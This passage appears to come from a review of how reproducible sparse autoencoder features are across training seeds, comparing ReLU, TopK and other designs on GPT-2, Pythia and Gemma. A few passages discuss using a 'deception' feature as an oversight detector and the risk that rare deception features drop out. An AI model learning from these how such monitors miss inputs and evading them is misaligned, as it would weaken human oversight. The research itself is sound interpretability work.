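| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.5% / 68.1% | 0.8% / 62.9% | 2.0% / 50.9% |

On Gemma-2-2B, the stable share falls with width at every layer, as Paulo and Belrose would expect. On Pythia-160M, the model they used, the stable share rises at every layer between 16,384 and 32,768 features. At layer 4 of both small models, wider SAEs have a smaller percentage of unstable features and a larger percentage of stable ones. The paper does not explain why the unstable share at layer 7 of Pythia-160M jumps from 9.6% to 46.8% at the largest width.

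A wider SAE learns more stable features, even where they make up a smaller share of the total. At layer 7 of GPT-2, the share hardly changes when the width quadruples, so the number of stable features rises from about 7,300 to about 28,300.

The table also doesn't suggest that larger language models have less repeatable features. Gemma-2-2B is the largest of the three and has the fewest unstable features in almost every comparison. The low figure for Llama 3 8B suggests that larger models do have less repeatable features, and Paulo and Belrose also found much lower overlap in that model than in smaller ones when the autoencoder's width was the same multiple of the activation's dimensions. But that comparison covers different activations, different training data and a stricter test. Four language models are too few, and the conditions differ too much, to establish a trend with model size.

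Depth has a clearer effect in some models. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features at width 16,384 falls from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10, and Gemma-2-2B shows a smaller decline. At width 65,536, the decline is smaller in GPT-2 and almost absent in Gemma-2-2B. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M's feedforward outputs, overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one. Overlap was higher for feedforward outputs than for the residual stream in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

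### More training and more data

Longer training makes runs more alike, up to a point. PW-MCC rose steadily during training for all seven designs that Song and colleagues tested. The BatchTopK SAEs were still improving when training ended after 500 million tokens, so that design can reach a higher score than it did in these runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues followed the trend much further, training TopK SAEs for GPT-2 (layer 7, width 16,384, k = 64) on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early on and then levelled off near 8%, or about 1,300 features per dictionary. The stable share kept rising, but at a slowing rate. So features of intermediate stability continued to become more reliable, while a small group still did not recur across runs. Even longer training could in principle shrink this group, but the flat curve does not suggest that it would.

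In an ordinary token sweep, adding tokens increases both the variety of the data and the number of training steps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of variety. They kept the settings of a 500-million-token run, including its number of training steps, but trained on only 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations. They then matched each resulting SAE's features one-to-one with those of the full run, checking both the encoder and the decoder.

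For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features were strictly matched with 5 million training tokens and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than in the full run at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 25 million, so someone who watched only reconstruction would stop training long before the features had settled. The 29% measures agreement with an SAE trained on ten times as much data, so it doesn't show how much two equally trained runs would agree.

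### The dispute over ReLU and TopK

Song and colleagues rank TopK first among seven designs and the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty last. The table shows each design's PW-MCC score for layer 8 of Pythia-160M, averaged over three seeds, and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over two seeds. P-Anneal is a variant of the L1 design whose penalty gradually changes during training to resemble a count of active features.

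| SAE design | Pythia-160M, width 16,384 | Gemma-2-2B, width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka with BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

They conclude that designs that directly control the number of active features are consistently more repeatable than designs with an L1-type penalty. The table only partly supports this, because the Gated SAE, which has an L1-type penalty, is more repeatable than the Matryoshka design on both models and more repeatable than JumpReLU on Pythia-160M.

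Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2, where ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features between runs than TopK SAEs did. ReLU kept its advantage over TopK when they controlled for sparsity. They also cite earlier work that found more than 90% of features shared between ReLU SAEs for GPT-2, though with narrower dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues agree with them, and also compare explained variance. Their SAEs all have 16,384 features and were trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k.

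| SAE design | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
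| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

One group averages similarities and the other two count features above a threshold, but this difference in metric can't account for the ReLU results. In the GPT-2 experiment, 81% of the ReLU features had a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. Even if every such match were exactly 0.7 and everything else scored zero, the average best match would be 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.54, which is higher than the 0.47 that Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE for Pythia-160M scored. One-to-one matching lowers scores slightly, but it made almost no difference where Gerasimov and colleagues checked it. Paulo and Belrose's encoder test is not the cause either, because the GPT-2 ranking is the same with decoder directions alone.

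The TopK results are fairly close, since an average similarity of 0.82 at k = 20 is compatible with a mean reappearance probability of 0.75 at k = 64. The studies' results differ mainly for ReLU, probably because the ReLU SAEs were trained differently or the language models were different.

Song and colleagues favour dead and very rare features as the explanation. Their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more of these features than their TopK and Gated SAEs, and the similarities of the matched ReLU features peaked at zero. If the live ReLU features were as consistent as the TopK features, at 0.82, and the dead ones scored a chance level of 0.15, about half the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.47. Song and colleagues do not report the number of dead features for each design or the scores without them, so this explanation remains untested.

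The training recipes differ in ways that could affect how many features die. Gerasimov and colleagues use an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective that trains dead features, those inactive for more than 20 batches, to reconstruct whatever the active features have missed. They also hold the decoder directions at length 1. Song and colleagues don't do this in their ReLU SAE, though they use other measures meant to keep its features alive. Their TopK SAE had few dead features without an auxiliary loss, so its high score doesn't depend on one. It is an open question whether an auxiliary loss would have helped their ReLU SAE.

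The choice of settings also affects the comparison. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues kept the most consistent setting for each type of SAE, which was the smallest k for TopK and the strongest penalty for ReLU. The two SAEs may not have had the same number of active features. Given the trend on GPT-2, choosing k = 20 rather than k = 64 probably raised TopK's score. But that choice doesn't explain ReLU's low score, which was already the best of six settings. All six penalties may have killed many features, or the ReLU SAEs may have needed more than 500 million tokens (the GPT-2 comparison used a billion).

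Reconstruction quality accounts for some of ReLU's stability advantage on GPT-2, but not all of it. At about the same number of active features, the ReLU SAE explains 83.3% of the variance and the TopK SAE 89.2%, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. When the two reconstruct about equally well (85.6% for ReLU with 91 active features and 86.2% for TopK with 32), ReLU still has far fewer unstable features (0.6% against 5.3%). But ReLU uses almost three times as many active features in that case, so neither comparison matches the SAEs on both sparsity and reconstruction.

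The trade-off between reconstruction and consistency isn't strict. JumpReLU with 93 active features matches the explained variance of TopK with 80, at 0.902, and has a third as many unstable features. Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off in their experiments, but they don't report explained variance for each design's most consistent setting, so their ranking doesn't show whether the most consistent SAEs also reconstructed well.

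The studies also used different language models. Both groups that favour ReLU compared the designs on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. A ranking from one model need not carry over to another. In Song and colleagues' results, JumpReLU is near the bottom on Pythia-160M, at 0.49, but level with BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.74. The width and the layer also changed, so the language model may not be the reason for the shift.

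Some proposed explanations concern the SAE designs rather than the experiments. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK is less stable because its output jumps when one feature displaces another among the k largest, which could give training more places to get stuck, but they did not test this. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute the instability to the hard limit on the number of active features, because TopK and BatchTopK behave almost identically on GPT-2. That comparison shows that it hardly matters whether the limit applies to each token or to a whole batch, but it does not establish that the limit causes the instability, since a ReLU SAE also differs from both in its penalty and reconstruction quality.

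One could test directly why the two rankings conflict by training ReLU and TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M with each group's recipe, at equal sparsity, and scoring them with and without dead features. If ReLU matched TopK on Pythia-160M once dead features were excluded, the rankings would no longer conflict.

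## Why does it matter whether the same features return?

Suppose a team trains an SAE on a language model and finds a feature that is active when the model makes a false statement. Strengthening the feature makes false statements more common. Another team repeats the training with a new seed, and its SAE has no such feature. The first team's result still holds, because anyone with the same SAE can add the same direction to the activations and see the same effect. But the second team's result casts doubt on the larger claim that the direction is one of the units the model uses in its computation. The arguments over consistency are mostly about how much of interpretability research depends on that claim.

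### Work that relies on repeatable features

Song and colleagues argue that new SAE designs should come with a consistency score as well as reconstruction and sparsity figures, partly because reconstruction alone can't settle how sparse an SAE should be. Reconstruction error keeps falling as k rises or the L1 penalty weakens, whereas consistency can fall at both extremes. The paper suggests reading error and consistency together. Acceptable reconstruction with a low PW-MCC may mean that k is too large, and poor reconstruction with a high PW-MCC may mean that it is too small. Reconstruction is also a poor guide to when to stop training. Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE can reconstruct well long before its features settle.

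Consistency alone isn't enough to choose an SAE's sparsity. In the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, the smallest k gave the most consistent features but the worst reconstruction.

Consistency also matters when researchers share SAEs. Training an SAE for a large model is expensive, so some groups publish theirs, often with an explanation of each feature, and others build on them. Everyone who downloads the same SAE finds the same features, so their studies can agree with one another even if a retrained SAE would not support them. If the features are consistent across training runs, many of the explanations can be reused for a replacement SAE. For scientists who use SAE features as variables in a study, Nelson and colleagues point out that identifiability keeps statistical power stable. Without it, the training seed could determine whether a study detects an effect.

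Consistency also matters to researchers who would rather study circuits, the groups of features that together carry out a computation, than single features. Song and colleagues argue that a circuit is no more dependable than the features in it. In the GPT-2 results, the mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. If ten features each returned with that probability, independently of one another, all ten would return in only 6% of new runs. If each had a probability of 0.95, the minimum for a stable feature, all ten would return in 60% of runs. Anyone who publishes a circuit could therefore make it more credible by checking how often its features return.

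A feature doesn't have to return in other training runs to be useful for steering a model or for ablation, which sets the feature's strength to zero. For example, a direction that makes a model more polite does so even if a run with another seed would not have found it. The seed matters more when the feature serves as a detector. An overseer who watches a "deception" feature relies on it being active in all cases of deception. If another run splits those cases among several features, or misses some of them, the detector will flag different inputs. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for uses like these. Even a perfectly consistent dictionary would not be enough for the overseer, since two encoders can activate different features from the same dictionary on the same input.

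Any particular intervention can be tested directly. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* compares how the model's output changes after ablating a feature and after ablating its match from another seed, and recommends the same comparison for steering. Anyone who only wants a reliable intervention can run this test on the few features involved and ignore the rest of the dictionary.

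Measuring consistency takes at least two training runs. Song and colleagues accept that in a single applied study, longer training or a wider search over settings may be a better use of the compute, as long as the study lists the missing check as a limitation. They also grant that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but they want claims about causes, safety or the model's basic units to be supported by measured stability.

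### Can two different dictionaries both be right?

Nelson and colleagues' more fundamental argument is that mechanistic interpretability assumes a network has a true mechanism. If two SAEs return different sets of features as candidate mechanisms, the sets cannot both be correct.

This follows only if the two sets of features give incompatible descriptions, and different descriptions can both be true. A town that lies 3 km east and 4 km north of a station also lies 4.95 km northeast and 0.71 km northwest of it. Each description follows from the other. Similarly, two pairs of features that span the same plane can describe the same activations in different coordinates.

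A conflict arises when someone also claims that the model uses one of the pairs. Suppose the next layer reads only the eastward coordinate. Ablating the east feature in the first pair changes the output, while ablating the north feature does nothing. In the second pair, ablating either feature changes the output, because both have an eastward component. These results are all correct, but only the first pair separates what the layer uses from what it doesn't. If the next layer instead reads only the distance from the station, every perpendicular pair describes the computation equally well, so no particular pair is the one the model uses.

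The argument therefore holds only where the model's computation depends on particular directions, not where it uses a plane or a larger subspace as a whole. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs lie in much the same subspace even though they don't match individually, so some of the disagreement between runs may be a harmless difference in coordinates.

*PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to solve differential equations, and fits three SAEs with different seeds to each network. Matched features had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35, which the paper attributes to different but equally valid decompositions of the same space. In support, it reports that its measure of how localised the causal effects are was stable across networks trained from different seeds. Showing that the decompositions are equally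 valid would instead require comparing the causal effects found by different SAEs on the same network.

Two dictionaries can also differ without either being wrong, if each is incomplete. If an SAE is too narrow for all the concepts in a model, the random seed may affect which ones it learns. Every feature in both dictionaries could then be genuine, but the absence of a feature from one of them would not show that the model lacks the concept.

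### A useful description or an inventory

Some early hopes for SAEs depended on listing every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that such a list might make it possible to check that the model will never lie. This check would miss any form of lying that had no feature in the dictionary. Because their features varied so much with the random seed, they recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a universal list of what the model uses.

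Paulo and Belrose also show that a single run misses some interpretable features. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature of two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, then used the explanation to distinguish text on which the feature is active from text on which it is not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the average score was 0.72. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but some features without a counterpart also scored well. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, though its nearest partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose such examples for their high scores, so the examples show that these features exist but not how common they are.

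In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) question the inventory view on other grounds. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Their experiments compare SAEs of different widths. Earlier work had found that a feature of a narrow SAE can split into several in a wider one. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three features, one active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text.

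To test completeness, Leask and colleagues use a method they call stitching, in which they add a feature from a wider SAE to a narrower one and see how the reconstruction error changes. The error falls if the narrower SAE lacked that information and rises if it already had it, because the information is then counted twice. When the error rises, they replace the overlapping features in the narrower SAE with the wider SAE's versions. Testing all combinations would take too long, so they use the cosine similarity of the decoder directions as a shortcut. In their GPT-2 SAEs, features from the wider SAE with no match above 0.7 tended to lower the error, and they call these features novel.

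They trained eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and between 35 and 44 active features on average. Of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 had no close match in the narrowest. One of these is active on the phrase "make sure". The narrowest SAE failed to capture something specific about inputs where this feature is active, since its squared error was 0.59 higher on them than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the wider SAE.

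A dictionary of 768 features is incomplete, but widening the SAE may not recover a full set of canonical units, because it can also make the features less atomic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six features can describe any coloured shape, with two active for a blue square. An SAE with nine features can instead learn one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. A sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though the model has six units.

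To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of their SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE has 2,304 features and uses about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only explanations of the meta-SAE features active for an original SAE feature, GPT-4o-mini picked that feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the meta-SAE's directions also closely resemble those that a narrower, ordinary SAE with 3,072 features learns from the activations.

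This is good evidence that the features of wide SAEs often have meaningful parts, but it doesn't settle whether the model uses each feature as a unit. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the directions, so it leaves out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Later layers might also use the Einstein direction as a whole, even though it is close to a sum of more general directions. Finding out would require testing how those layers respond to the whole direction and to its parts.

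Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical dictionary, and they advise trying several widths and using the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Song and colleagues respond to this pragmatic view by noting that their TopK SAEs reach a PW-MCC of about 0.8. They argue that a decomposition is more useful to science if its parts are stable.

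That reply addresses variation between seeds, but the problems Leask and colleagues found arise even when seeds agree. Their GPT-2 SAEs used a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, and according to Paulo and Belrose, more than 90% of the features in such SAEs recurred from seed to seed. The same design can therefore give highly repeatable features at one width and still give different units at another. Agreement between seeds shows that a dictionary is reproducible at a given width and sparsity, but it doesn't show that the dictionary is complete or that its features are atomic.

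### What a feature's return predicts

A feature's return in another run could still be evidence about that feature, whether or not canonical units exist. Song and colleagues tested whether matched features have similar meanings, using two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M with 16,384 features and k = 20. For each feature, they collected the ten passages on which it was most active, out of 100,000 texts, and had GPT-4.1 describe what the passages had in common. The same model then rated how similar the descriptions of two matched features were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages come from 20 pairs in each group:

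| Cosine similarity of the pair | Average similarity of the explanations | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 to 0.113 | 1.71 | 0.2% |
| 0.113 to 0.195 | 2.19 | 1.9% |
| 0.195 to 0.336 | 3.27 | 6.0% |
| 0.336 to 0.58 | 4.12 | 8.7% |
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.28 | 83.3% |

The trend is steep, and most pairs are in the top group. But that group runs from 0.58 to 1, so the table doesn't show whether a pair at 0.65 means the same thing in both runs. Some concepts also recur with directions too different to pass the usual threshold of 0.7. For example, one pair in the group below 0.58 consists of two features for the word "yellow", with explanations rated 9 out of 10. The explanations cover only the passages with the strongest activations, so two features with the same description could still differ on passages where they activate more weakly.

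Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether features that return also matter more to the language model. In their main GPT-2 SAEs (width 16,384, k = 64), they masked randomly chosen features by setting their strengths to zero. They masked stable and unstable features in separate tests, repeating each test ten times. Because unstable features are less active, they masked four times as many of them. Masking the unstable features reduced the explained variance only slightly, while masking the stable ones reduced it substantially.

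The effect on prediction was similar. When they replaced GPT-2's activations with the masked reconstructions, the next-token loss rose much more if the masked features were stable. Masking four unstable features for every stable one should, if anything, have raised the loss more for the unstable features. Stable features are active about two and a half times as often, so masking four unstable features removes about 1.6 times as many activations as masking one stable feature. But stable features reach high strengths more often, which offsets part of this difference.

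The two measures are not independent evidence, because a worse reconstruction will usually also worsen the model's predictions. Features that account for a lot of variance are also expected to return more often, since training minimises the reconstruction error and so strongly favours learning them in every run. The experiment shows that stable features carry most of the information in these dictionaries that GPT-2 needs to predict text, but not that each stable feature is a unit of GPT-2's computation.

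The pattern can also reverse for the most important features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied five models whose activations vary far more along one direction than along the others, because of a few extremely large values. Only 5–11% of the 50 most important features returned in another run, compared with 47–63% of all features, because different runs covered the dominant direction with different sets of features. After the researchers removed that direction from the SAE's input, 73–99.5% of the top 50 returned. The problem affected TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs but not ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The masking experiment could easily have missed such an effect, because it drew its features at random from a dictionary of 16,384, of which the top 50 are a tiny part.

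The explanations of stable and unstable features also differ. Among GPT-2 features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in the explanations of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable feature is active on words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one on "no longer" and similar expressions. Given only the explanations of 50 stable and 50 unstable features, GPT-5 classified 88 of the 100 correctly.

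### Explanations without a trained model

A good explanation of a feature may not remove the need for a second training run. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much such explanations prove. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. The SAEs were TopK with k = 32 and had 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted words in a text.

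In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it occurred. Scores then dropped almost to chance. This suggests that random models score well because, although they have learned nothing, they still receive a consistent vector for each token. An SAE can then find features that respond to only one or a few tokens, which are easy to explain.

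Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how many different tokens each feature responds to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only a few. The researchers stress that their result shows only that high average explanation scores can't prove that SAEs find learned features in trained models, not that SAEs fail to find them.

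Explanations could also score highly in Gerasimov and colleagues' control with a random GPT-2, where the share of stable features collapsed. Consistency showed a failure that the explanation scores did not. The share may have collapsed because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the SAE's 16,384 features, so each run could pick out different tokens. This could be tested separately, for example with an SAE wide enough for the whole vocabulary. If its features were stable even in a random model, a high consistency score would no longer be evidence that the model had learned anything.

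### What a preference for consistency can hide

A consistent feature can still be a wrong account of the model. Two SAEs with the same design have the same biases, so they can both learn a feature that the model doesn't use, such as the "blue square" in the colour example. Even when a feature returns in every run, experiments on the model are needed to check whether the model uses it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that consistent dictionaries can give plausible but unfaithful explanations, and they want separate tests of faithfulness alongside PW-MCC. They worry that people will take a high score as proof, above all in medicine, law and security.

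Rare features are usually the least consistent, so a researcher who kept only the features that return across training runs would lose many of them. Song and colleagues give features for minority groups, languages with little training data and infrequent behaviours as examples of what might disappear. Deliberate deception, which a safety audit would look for, could be one such behaviour.

Discarding unstable features can also reduce accuracy somewhat. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from features that had returned in many runs, then trained it briefly. Some of its features shifted toward directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

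The masking experiment can't show that rare features are unimportant, because its measures are averages over all tokens. If a feature is active on one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss on each of those tokens by a drastic 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. Testing whether such a feature matters requires measuring its effect on the few inputs where it is active.

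## Why do training runs settle on different features?

Researchers partly guess an SAE's width and the number of features it may use at once, and bad guesses are one proposed reason why runs disagree. Other explanations concern the model's activations, where several features may share a small region or a concept may not be a single direction. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic data because it lets researchers change one suspected cause at a time.

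### Too many features or too few

Song and colleagues trained an SAE with 160 features on synthetic data that had 80 true features. The learned features matched the true ones more closely (GT-MCC 0.95) than they matched those from other runs (PW-MCC 0.77). When ranked by similarity to the true features, the learned features still scored high well past the 80th, so some true features had more than one close match. One run might learn two versions of a true feature, tilted 15 degrees to either side of it, and the next run might learn two versions tilted in other directions. Both pairs reconstruct the data about equally well, so minimizing the loss can lead to either.

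A rough calculation suggests that most of the disagreement between runs comes from the surplus features, which aren't needed to represent the data. If the best 80 features of each run have a cosine of 0.95 with the true features, and their errors are independent, two runs' versions of the same true feature have a cosine of about 0.95², or 0.90. For the average over all 160 pairs to be 0.77, the other 80 pairs can average at most about 0.64.

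An SAE with only 80 features for 800 true ones has to leave out or merge most of them. Its scores of 0.75 for recovery and 0.60 for agreement are closer to chance than they look. A follow-up with the same numbers of features produced nearly the same scores (0.74 and 0.62) on activations with only 20 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 800 others has an absolute cosine of about 0.67, and two random dictionaries of width 80 would score a little over 0.5 for agreement. The SAE had therefore recovered very little. The experiment shows that a severe shortage of features prevents both recovery and agreement, but it gives little evidence about the effect of a milder shortage.

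The follow-up also divided the 800 true features into groups, and each data point used features from only one group. As the number of groups rose from 1 to 100, PW-MCC rose from 0.62 to 0.67 while GT-MCC stayed near 0.74, so runs can agree more with each other without matching the true features more closely.

### Common and rare features in one SAE

Natural language has a few very common words and topics and many rare ones. To imitate this, Song and colleagues put the 800 true features into ten groups of 80 and made the probability of the i-th group proportional to 1/i. In an SAE with 80 features, the number of features representing each group was roughly proportional to p^1.34, where p is the group's probability. By this formula, the most common group (34% of the data) gets about 36 features and the rarest (3.4%) gets fewer than 2, a 22-fold difference in features for a tenfold difference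 in frequency.

Song and colleagues conclude that one SAE can have too many features for common concepts and too few for rare ones. Their ten-group experiment shows no surplus, since even 36 features are too few for a group of 80. Their larger experiment, with 50,000 groups of 8 true features and an SAE of width 1,000, probably has both a surplus and a shortage. If the exponent of 1.34 also holds there, the most common group gets about 67 features for its 8 true ones, roughly the 20 most common groups have too many, and all the others have too few.

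In this larger experiment, features that were active more often were also more similar across runs. The trend was weak at widths of 80 and 160, clear at 1,000 and strong at 10,000. This fits the idea that common features settle first and that a wider SAE lets less common ones settle too. But if surplus features differ across runs, similarity should dip again among the most common features. It did not on Pythia-160M, where the most frequently active features were the most similar, at 0.96.

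The larger experiment also can't show that the common features were recovered correctly. Each data point uses 8 features from a group of only 8, so they are always active together. If their strengths are Gaussian, as in the paper's basic set-up, the points from one group form an eight-dimensional cloud that many other sets of 8 directions could also produce. As with the evenly filled plane, the data determine the group's subspace but not the features within it.

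### A badly chosen k

In the synthetic test of k, recovery was worse when k was too small than when it was too large, so Song and colleagues advise anyone who is unsure to err on the large side, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5.

That advice is questionable if the aim is consistency. The test measured how well SAEs recovered the truth, not whether runs agreed, and on GPT-2 every increase in k made TopK features less stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a much sharper drop for SAEs of width 8,192 on layer 3 of Pythia-70m. With three runs at each setting, 64% of the features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

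At k = 256, 69% of the features were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Adjusting the similarity threshold to the chance level at each k did not eliminate the drop in stability. Near-duplicate features, which Song and colleagues expect when k is too large, can't explain the drop because they were rare within the dictionaries at every k. A more likely explanation is that the limit on active features barely constrains the choice of dictionary. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 dimensions, and with 256 features available for each input, a great many dictionaries can reconstruct them well. The data then provide little basis for choosing one dictionary over another, as in the plane example with k = 2.

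### Features that share a small region

A feature can fail to reappear in another run even when that run covers the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this in their 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2. They first measured the effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions spreads over, of the stable and unstable features. In samples of equal size, it was about 620 of the 768 dimensions for stable features and 450 to 500 for unstable ones.

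They then found the main directions among one run's unstable features. These directions accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would already capture about 65% of any vector's squared length.

In a more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions alone. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 at best, was 0.67 to 0.73, depending on how strictly they defined "unstable". It did almost as well on features from a run it wasn't trained on. About a tenth of the features were unstable, so labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.18. This suggests that unstable features tend to lie in a particular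 region, and that this region is the same across runs. But a region of several hundred dimensions can contain thousands of dissimilar directions, so an interpreter who knows the region can still predict little about which features a run will find there.

To see whether a shared region could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary features, which point in general directions, and 20 features that lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of 8 of these 100 features, each at strength 1. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run of a TopK SAE and closely matched the true features. The features that corresponded to the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

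An SAE can use one feature to represent two features from the plane. For example, if an activation contains the features at 20 and 80 degrees, their sum is also in the plane, at 50 degrees with length 1.73, so a single feature at 50 degrees can represent both. About half of all activations contain two or more features from the plane, so there are many such sums, and many directions would be useful for representing them. This shortcut doesn't work for ordinary features, because each of their 3,160 pairs has a sum in a different direction.

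Many of the learned features must also point partly out of the plane, because different choices of direction within it can't fully explain why so few features have a match in another run. At the paper's usual threshold of 0.7, a feature matches any direction within about 46 degrees of it, so four features spread evenly around the plane would match every direction in it. If each run placed 20 features there, even at random angles, nearly all of them would have a match. A probability of 0.25 is about what one would expect if the other run had a single feature in the plane.

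Training runs may settle on different features because the SAE has more features than it needs. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to produce any point in the plane with positive strengths. An SAE as wide as the true dictionary could therefore cover the plane with three features and have 17 left over, and the data would do little to determine where those 17 point. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same contrast between ordinary and confined features for several other subspace sizes and values of k, but those cases would also have a surplus if the subspace has far fewer dimensions than features.

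The data contain evidence of the individual features in the plane, because about a third of the activations include exactly one of them. Gerasimov and colleagues used these cases to recover some of the features. They took inputs on which one unstable SAE feature was active, subtracted the contribution of all the other active features, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. So in this example, the SAE's training missed features that could be recovered from the data. The procedure requires knowing how many features the plane contains. Retraining the encoder around the corrected directions did not improve the reconstruction, so training an SAE to reconstruct does not appear to favour finding the true features.

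### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

The days of the week are hard to describe as seven unrelated directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the activations for the days form a ring in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with neighbouring days next to each other. Colours, years and temperatures form other curves and surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds. When the researchers moved activations step by step from one value toward the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the ring is not just an effect of how the data was plotted.

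An SAE can represent a ring by using the same small group of features for every day on the ring and varying their strengths. It can also tile the ring, with each feature active on one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many tilings are equally valid, so different seeds may produce different ones.

In tests on synthetic mixtures of 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, a TopK SAE of width 512 came closest to representing each shape with a small fixed group of features at about k = 4. With a smaller k, it split each shape among unrelated features, and with a larger k, it used many redundant ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs of five designs needed many more features for each manifold than the manifold has dimensions. For years, for example, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others responded to the decade.

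This redundancy could let runs differ, but the paper's main experiments vary the SAE's design, width and sparsity, not its seed. A shifted tiling also doesn't necessarily count as instability. If eight features tile a flat ring at 45-degree intervals and the next run shifts them all by half an interval, each feature still has a match 22.5 degrees away, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, so PW-MCC falls only slightly. Tilings could leave features unmatched if the concept occupies many more dimensions or each tile is very wide.

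This explanation also fits the unstable features on GPT-2 poorly, since word beginnings such as "Tro" don't obviously lie along a smooth curve the way days and years do. The unstable features look more like the spelling features that researchers have used to study splitting and absorption.

### Splitting and absorption

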